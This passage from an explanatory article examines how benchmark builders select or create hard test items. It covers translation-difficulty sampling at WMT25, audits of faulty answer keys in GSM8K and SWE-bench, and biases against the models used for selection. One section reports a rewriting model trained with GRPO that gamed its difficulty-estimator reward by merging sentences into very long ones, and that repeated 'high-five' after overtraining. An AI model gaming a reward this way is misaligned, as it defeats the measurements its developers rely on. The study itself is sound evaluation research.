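All the methods did better than random selection, whose 90% interval over 100 draws was about ±0.3 points. Selecting by difficulty alone helped least. Using difficulty predicted from the text gained 0.5 points over random selection, while using predicted diversity of translations gained 1.3. The best criterion favored texts on which the automatic metric ranked the systems in the same order as on the full set. This criterion resembles discrimination in item response theory.

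The gains are small but can save money. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that their methods achieve the same result as random selection with about 70% as many human ratings. Each subset's overlap with the full set doesn't explain the gains, because random subsets overlap with it too.

A text with varied translations may still produce no gap in quality, because two translations can use different words and be equally good. Selecting for diversity does at least exclude texts that every system translates identically.

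### WMT25, a contest with selected texts

The 2025 contest used difficulty and diversity one after the other. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the procedure under the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets":

1. The organisers collected more news, speech and social media texts than they needed. For literature, education and dialogue they didn't have enough material to be selective.
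2. They had Sentinel-src-25 score every paragraph and averaged the scores for each document.
3. They kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty and removed garbled ones by hand.
4. After the systems had translated the test, they chose the half with the most diverse translations for human rating.

The selection was much stricter than in the earlier experiment. For speech, the organisers gathered about 2,700 videos per source language and took a short extract from each. The difficulty step discarded 90% of the extracts, and the manual check removed about two thirds of the rest.

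Scores were no longer close to the maximum. Even the best system in a language often scored below 90 on a passage, although for most passages at least one system scored above 90. But more had changed than the difficulty sampling: the passages were now about 100 words long, the organisers had limited English news to opinion pieces because of their more complex style, and the systems and many of the languages were different.

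The literary texts were not selected for difficulty, so they offer a partial comparison. Across 11 language pairs with English as the source, the best system's average score was 94.5 for literature, 89.0 for social media, 87.5 for news and 82.8 for speech. These averages exclude Maasai, for which even the best translations were almost unusable. But in 2024, literature was no easier than social media and slightly harder than news, judging by the average score of all systems. The change between the years fits the idea that selection made the other texts harder.

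The English literary material in 2025 was two chapters of a single amateur story, which may have been easy. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's style. They attribute the low scores on speech texts mainly to errors in the automatic transcripts. A speech text can therefore be hard because a system has to guess what the speaker said, which is a different skill from translating a difficult sentence.

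The contest separated the best system from the rest in 11 of the 16 language pairs with human ratings, according to paired tests at the 5% level. In the other five, at least two systems shared first place, and for English to Italian four did. In English to Chinese, the winner's average was only 0.2 points above the next system's, but a paired test can detect a small, consistent advantage.

The results don't show how much of this separation came from choosing hard texts. They include no comparison with a random selection from the same pool, and the diversity step should also help.

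Choosing hard texts also can't make up for unreliable ratings. For English to Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-rated nine translations of 40 documents after finding that the official raters had overlooked nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. GPT-4.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.8 to 89.3 in the official ratings of these documents, but Gemini led 87.4 to 82.8 in the new ones.

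### Scores on the 2026 test

Scores on the 2026 test vary widely, but not necessarily because the test is harder. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation model from the AI company Cohere and compares it with other systems. It reports scores for 14 of the systems on both the WMT26 test and WMT24++, which extends the 2024 test to more languages. The scores span 16.2 points on WMT26 but only 5.2 on WMT24++.

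The two columns come from different scoring methods, however. A language model judged the WMT26 translations with a method modelled on ESA, while a trained metric, xCOMET, scored those for WMT24++. The judge may simply use more of its scale. The order of the systems changed as well: Google Translate was among the best on WMT24++, with 80.8, and last of the 14 on WMT26, with 68.2. A change of metric could account for that too. (The paper's main author also helps to organise the WMT contest, as the paper discloses.)

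Cohere's researchers also used difficulty sampling to choose training texts, but they measured difficulty by having an early version of their model translate the texts. It translated more than 90% of the available documents without major errors, as judged by another model. The researchers kept mainly the documents on which it did make major errors. This takes more computation than predicting difficulty from the text, but it shows where the particular model they want to improve fails.

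### Rewriting texts to make them harder

Because naturally hard texts are scarce, some researchers change easy ones to make them harder. An estimator such as Sentinel can guide the changes, but its errors are a bigger problem here than when it selects from existing texts. A program that searches for any wording with a high predicted difficulty is likely to find wordings that the estimator rates as harder than they are.

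Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, replaced words in 200 short English texts, using Sentinel-src-25 to decide which replacements to try. Their most aggressive method first searches for word fragments that raise the predicted difficulty, even if the text turns into nonsense. It then looks for replacements that make the text more probable according to a language model, in the hope of making it fluent while keeping it difficult. In one case, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

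The table compares the original texts with three kinds of changed text. A lower Sentinel score means higher predicted difficulty. xCOMET rates translations from 0 to 1, and people rated a smaller set of 25 texts from 1 to 5.

| Texts | Sentinel | xCOMET | Grammar (people) | Plausibility (people) | Translation quality (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
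| Two words replaced by a language model | 0.18 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Whole words replaced using Sentinel | 0.02 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Two-phase method | 0.00 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The two-phase method clearly lowered the automatic quality score for all three translation models. Human ratings fell by 1.6 points for the grammar of the English texts but by only 0.4 for translation quality, with overlapping 95% intervals. Using Sentinel to help replace whole words gave the same xCOMET score as asking a language model to replace two words, but produced worse English. The language model's measure of fluency didn't detect the damage to the English, and the two-phase texts scored as well on it as the originals.

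Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the English texts of WMT25. They rewarded it for raising the estimated difficulty while keeping the grammar correct, the meaning similar and the length roughly the same. The main reward came from a Sentinel model in one version and, in others, from COMET, a metric that scored Italian translations of the rewritten texts.

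The version trained with Sentinel tended to join all the sentences in a text into a single, very long one. The average text grew only from 120 to 127 words, but RIX, a readability measure that counts long words per sentence, rose from 3.5 to 21.6. The Sentinel score fell from −1.56 to −2.01, which should have meant worse translations, but the average COMET score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

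In one example, two sentences about children buying anti-ageing products, totalling 30 words, became one 56-word sentence. Sentinel's score fell from −0.32 to −0.85, while the COMET scores of both translation systems rose slightly. Long sentences in the training data may well have had worse translations for reasons other than their length.

The weakness may not be equally strong in the estimator WMT25 used. Zogaj and colleagues list a checkpoint called sentinel-ref-mqm, which isn't one of the two that Proietti's team released for estimating difficulty. However, Sentinel-src-24's preference for length suggests a similar weakness.

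Rewards from actual translations worked better. The version that averaged COMET scores over two translation systems lowered the average score from 0.63 to 0.48, and its texts had fewer long words per sentence than the originals. People then rated translations into German, a language the training hadn't used. Their average rating for translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, while their ratings for grammar fell from 69.8 to 67.1 and for naturalness from 67.1 to 60.0. When trained for too long, this version also failed, repeating phrases such as "high-five" over and over.

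Selecting existing texts is safer than rewriting them, because people wrote every sentence in the pool. But the smaller the share of texts an evaluator keeps, the more the selection depends on the estimator's biases. If the evaluator keeps only a tenth of a large pool, as WMT25 did for speech, a bias toward long sentences could affect the test considerably. An evaluator can check for this by comparing sentence lengths in the selected texts and the full pool, and by having a few systems translate a sample of both.

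## What else changes when only hard questions are kept

The translation studies found that a difficulty estimator that favours long sentences can change what a test contains. Keeping only hard questions has other side effects, even when every difficulty estimate is right. A larger share of the questions in a hard subset are faulty than in the full benchmark. The subset also disadvantages the models whose failures were used to select it, and it becomes easy as models improve.

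### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and a model answers 97% of the other 970 items correctly. If it never happens to give the answer in a wrong key, it fails 30 faulty items and about 29 sound ones. Faulty items then make up 3% of the benchmark but 51% of the model's failures. If e is the share of wrong keys and p is the model's accuracy on sound items, the faulty share of its failures is

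e / ( e + (1 − e)(1 − p) )

With 3% wrong keys, the share rises quickly as the model improves.

| Accuracy on sound items | Faulty share of the model's failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 97% | 51% |
| 99% | 76% |

Keeping only the items that several strong models fail further raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a wrong key affects every model, while the models' own mistakes differ. If three models with 97% accuracy made independent errors, their shared failures would include all 30 faulty items and almost certainly no sound ones. Real models share many errors, so faulty items would make up a smaller share of those failures.

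Faulty items that every model fails lower every score without changing the ranking. On the 59 items that the model in the example failed, a flawless model would score only 49%. The ranking can change when weaker models pass faulty items that stronger models fail. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. One item asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means woman. The item tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype, and models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

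### What audits of benchmarks have found

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions, corrected wrong answer keys, and compared how many errors the models made before and after. The table shows the results for three of the benchmarks, averaged over 24 models. SVAMP contains elementary mathematics problems, like GSM8K, and the Winograd questions are an older version of the kind in WinoGrande.

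| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Errors per model before | Errors per model after | Share of errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Faulty questions made up 9% of the GSM8K sample but caused about half of the errors. A typical model lost only about five points on those 27 questions, so models often give the expected answer even to a badly written question. The share of errors caused by faulty questions varies a lot between benchmarks. On Winograd, most of the errors were real mistakes by the models. For example, an evaluator looking for hard questions would want to keep one in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". The correct answer is the coffee, but most of the models chose the pen.

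The counts of faulty questions are minimums, because the team didn't inspect questions on which all the models matched the key.

Truong and colleagues use models' results to choose which questions people should inspect for faults. On a sound question, however hard, stronger models should do better than weaker ones, so results on that question should correlate positively with results on the others. The team calculated these correlations for nine benchmarks, using between 40 and 91 models for each. Reviewers inspected the 50 questions with the lowest average correlation in each benchmark. In the benchmark with the most confirmed faults, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. That rate applies only to these 50 questions, which were selected because they looked the most suspicious.

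This method can't assess an item that every model fails, because the results for that item don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. It also works better with more models from more organisations. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Some faults can't be found by reading only the question and its answer key. The answer to one GSM8K problem is seven dollars, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Reviewers found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 93% of those were grading faults. A grading fault can affect one model on many questions if that model always writes its answers in a format the program rejects. Errors of all kinds can distort a ranking considerably. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

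### Often-failed programming tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is the audit closest to difficulty-based sampling. It covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the task description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.

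The faulty tasks, about 82, make up at least 16% of the full benchmark, even though three experts had independently reviewed each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. An earlier check of the whole benchmark therefore doesn't replace a new check of the hard part.

Some models pass tasks that should be nearly impossible; GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly mention as a requirement. The model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Success on such a task depends on what a model saw in training, so a hard subset with many of these tasks could spread the scores widely and still be a poor measure of programming ability.

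OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Leading models had passed 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests are too weak to reject incomplete solutions, which the engineers listed as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. An evaluator who checks only the items that models fail won't find these weak tests. Weak tests also make an item look easier than it is, so with sound tests it might have belonged in the hard subset.

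### Checking the keys after selection

Selecting hard questions makes a careful check more necessary but also less work, because reviewers need to examine only the items that the evaluator intends to keep. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) selected potentially hard tasks before reviewing them for *DEONTICBENCH*, a benchmark of 6,232 tasks on applying written rules, such as calculating someone's tax or an airline's baggage fee. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt every task twice by writing a program in the logic language Prolog, and counted a task as potentially hard if at least one of the six attempts failed. People then reviewed these tasks and removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. The team put 251 tasks in the hard set and returned the other hard tasks to the training data.

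Scores on one part of the hard set suggest that it may still contain faults. This part has 78 yes-or-no questions on housing law. Guessing would usually score 40 or more on the paper's measure, macro F1, which gives both answers equal weight. When the eight main models answered directly, without writing a program, they scored between 17 and 32. Unusable output counts as wrong, but it was less common with direct answers. The models therefore seem to have agreed on the opposite of the key. The questions may mislead all the models in the same way, or some of the keys may be wrong. Experts in housing law would have to recheck the questions to find out.

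Reviewers make mistakes too. In 2024, fourteen experts produced MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. Vendrow and colleagues independently checked 100 of its mathematics questions and disagreed on one, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Having several people review each question, as OpenAI did, reduces this risk. Reviewers should also see some of the models' answers, or they will miss grading faults.

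### Bias against the models used for selection

Suppose two models each score 90% on 1,000 items and their errors are independent. If an evaluator keeps only the 100 items that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% on them and the second scores about 90%, although the two are equally good.

Shared errors reduce this bias. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across items, the second model's expected score on the subset is 90% × (1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, it is 45%.

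Asking the first model again also reduces the bias, because some of its failures were bad luck. If r is the correlation between its first and second attempts, its expected score on the second attempt is 90% × (1 − r), or 18% when r is 0.8. The gap between the two models then falls from 90 points to 27. It disappears only if the first model's two attempts are no more correlated with each other than the two models' answers are.

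Models can make quite different errors. Vendrow and colleagues asked models which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event in more than 85% of cases, while some other models had no trouble with the same wording. An evaluator who selected questions that those three models got wrong would collect many of this kind and conclude that the other models were much better.

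In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested AFLite, the filter that Sakaguchi and colleagues used to remove easily predicted items from WinoGrande. They based the filter on each of 18 models and found that stronger models produced harder tests for all of them. Phang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on ANLI and AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model. Questions written against stronger models lowered scores generally, but the targeted model's score fell the most.

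A similar bias may affect some of the conclusions about DeonticBench. The hard set was selected using the failures of three models, including GPT-5.2. Dou and colleagues scored these models on it along with others, including GPT-5.1, that weren't used in the selection. GPT-5.1 scored higher than the newer GPT-5.2 in 12 of 15 comparisons, across five subjects and three ways of prompting. Dou and colleagues suggest that stronger general reasoning doesn't carry over directly to these tasks, but the selection itself may have lowered GPT-5.2's scores relative to GPT-5.1's.

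The evidence for a bias is only suggestive. The other two selecting models did well on some subjects, and o3 had the best tax-calculation score of the eight main models. The margins of error are also wide, often 10 to 19 points in each direction. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 on all the tasks would help show how much of the difference comes from selection.

The selection may be unfair to a method as well as to a model. All six attempts used Prolog, so the hard set contains tasks on which writing a program had failed at least once. On yes-or-no questions about tax law, seven of the eight main models did better by answering directly than by writing a program. Direct answers may be better for these questions, but the selection would favour them even if they were not.

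The simplest remedy is to use models that are not being compared to select the questions. The evaluator should also exclude models closely related to the compared ones, since they probably share many of the same errors. If some of the compared models must be used, including many others reduces the influence of each. With 50 models, one model's result changes the share that fail a question by only two percentage points. The evaluator should also collect new answers for the comparison instead of reusing the ones used to select the questions.

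Using all the compared models equally to select items is fair to those models but not to later ones. If the evaluator keeps every item that either of the two models in the example failed, the subset has about 190 items and each model scores about 47%. A third model that is just as good, with independent errors, would score about 90% on it.

### Changes in subject and style

Hard items are rarely spread evenly over the subjects in a benchmark. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are about law and half about mathematics. Model A scores 90% on law and 70% on mathematics, and model B scores 74% and 82%. A leads on the full benchmark by 80% to 78%. In a subset where 80% of the items are about mathematics, B leads by 80% to 74% if each model's accuracy in each subject stays the same. Both rankings are valid, but the subset gives mathematics four times as much weight as law.

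Selecting hard questions changed the mix of years among the immigration appeals in DeonticBench. The full set of 242 appeals includes 11 from 2022, and all 11 are in the hard set of 28. That year's share rose from 5% to 39%, while the share from 2024 fell from 78% to 39%, and no cases from 2025 remained. The hard set has the same balance of accepted and dismissed appeals as the full set, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the change.

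The legal texts that come with each housing law question averaged 2,219 tokens in the full set but only 588 in the hard set. A model's score on the hard questions is therefore a poor measure of how well it handles long legal texts.

An evaluator can preserve the mix of subjects by keeping the same fraction of each subject's items, as Proietti and colleagues did with translation texts. The selection may still shift within a subject, for example toward trick questions or short texts, so the evaluator should also compare the lengths, dates and formats of the selected items with those of the full set. Small subjects may have too few hard items for a separate score.

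It is sometimes possible to estimate the full score from the results on a harder test. A model's full score is

full score = Σ (share of all items at difficulty h) × (accuracy at difficulty h)

On the imaginary benchmark from the earlier sections, a model of ability 3 passes 99.8% of the easy items, 95.3% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. On a test with 100 items of each kind, it would score 81.7%. Weighting the three accuracies by the original shares of 70%, 20% and 10% gives 93.9%, the same as its score on the full benchmark.

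*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) tested this correction on image classifiers. It made three image collections harder, for instance by adding more of the hardest images, and sorted the images into five difficulty levels. One classifier scored 76.7% on the original CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 69.1% on a harder version. The corrected estimate for the original was 76.4%.

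The correction was less accurate when the researchers also balanced the types of object among the hard images. For a simple system on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the estimate was 78.8% and the actual score was 75.0%. Balancing the types had changed which images appeared at each level of difficulty. The same problem would arise if a subset's hard items came mainly from one subject. A subset with no easy items also can't be used to measure accuracy on easy items.

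The correction also does not remove the bias against the models used to select the questions, because the questions that one of these models failed are harder for it than other questions with the same average difficulty.

The image experiments give another reason to report the full score alongside the score on hard items. In one case, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained a simple system on a version of CIFAR-10 with more of the hardest images and none of the easiest. Its accuracy on the original mix was 24.5%, compared with 43.2% for the same kind of system trained on that mix. The effect may be weaker in language models, but a developer who tests only on hard items wouldn't notice if a model became worse at easy ones.

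### Comparing scores over time

A hard subset eventually becomes easy as models improve, and then it separates them less well. On the 100 hard items in the imaginary benchmark, models of ability 2 and 4 score 46 points apart. Models of ability 6 and 8 score only 4 points apart, with a separation of 1.8, below the usual threshold for significance. A benchmark designed to be hard can also become easy. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

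Ling and colleagues recommend testing a subset on newly released models and updating it when it no longer covers their behaviour or separates them well. But each update creates a different test. If a model scores 60% on one year's hard subset and its successor scores 55% on the next year's, the scores alone don't show which model is better.

While the older model is still available, the evaluator can run it on the new subset. Otherwise, the old and new subsets need some items in common. Suppose they share 40 items of similar difficulty, of which the older model passes 50% and the newer one 73%. On the simple item response theory curve, the newer model's ability is then one unit higher than the older model's. If the newer model passes 50% of the new items, those items are one unit harder than the shared ones, and the older model should pass about 27% of them.

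Forty shared items are too few to link the two tests precisely. The 95% interval for the difference in ability runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 units. With 400 shared items it would run from about 0.7 to 1.3, but a typical hard subset doesn't have that many.

Shared items also stay in use longer, which gives them more time to leak into training data. If the newer model has memorised some of them, its gain in ability will look too large, and the new items will look harder than they are. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the shared items private.

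### Leaving a saturated benchmark alone

Saturation isn't always a problem, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* describes it as neutral. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill and several models score near the ceiling, they may have mastered that skill. Keeping only the few questions that models still fail would then exaggerate small differences between models that are all good enough. Developers can still use the full benchmark to check that new models haven't lost the skill.

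Near-perfect scores don't always mean mastery. Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers abandon benchmarks too early, when scores reach 90% to 95% and people blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. They propose correcting the benchmark and using it until models get everything right. On the 274 GSM8K questions that remained after their corrections, each of the 24 models they tested in January 2025 made between 1 and 19 errors. A model that made no errors on 274 questions could still fail up to about 1.1% of similar ones, at the upper end of a 95% interval. That rate could matter in accounting software that handles thousands of calculations a day.

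A corrected benchmark can show how reliable a model is but still be unable to rank the best ones. If two models make one and three errors on those 274 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing a subset won't help, because the models' results differ on at most four questions.

Before using a hard subset, it is therefore useful to count the sound items on which the compared models disagree. The top four models in Schmidt's actuarial test could disagree on at most eight items, which is too few. The top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified disagreed on 164 tasks, which might be enough if the tasks were sound, but OpenAI's audit casts doubt on whether they are.

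### Writing new items

If too few useful items remain, benchmark developers can write new ones. New items can be harder than anything in the old benchmark and can cover skills it left out. If the developers keep them private, models can't have seen them in training. The main disadvantages are that new items are expensive to write and that scores on them can't be compared with older results.

SWE-Bench Pro shows that new items aren't necessarily better. Like SWE-bench Verified, it consists of changes programmers made to real software, with tests they wrote for their own purposes. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Writing them takes more work, but the developers can make sure that each task's description and tests agree.

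Ling and colleagues suggest choosing a small, informative set of items before a benchmark's release instead of publishing many redundant ones and selecting from them later. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends larger test sets or harder items, so that real differences between models exceed the chance error. Developers can follow both recommendations if the items they leave out wouldn't have separated the models anyway. But they can only judge this from the models available at the time, and items that no model can solve yet may be the most useful a year later.

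*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also advises developers to set rules in advance for when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. For example, developers could commit to revising a benchmark when the top five models are no longer statistically distinguishable, and to retiring it when reviewers find that most remaining failures come from faulty items.
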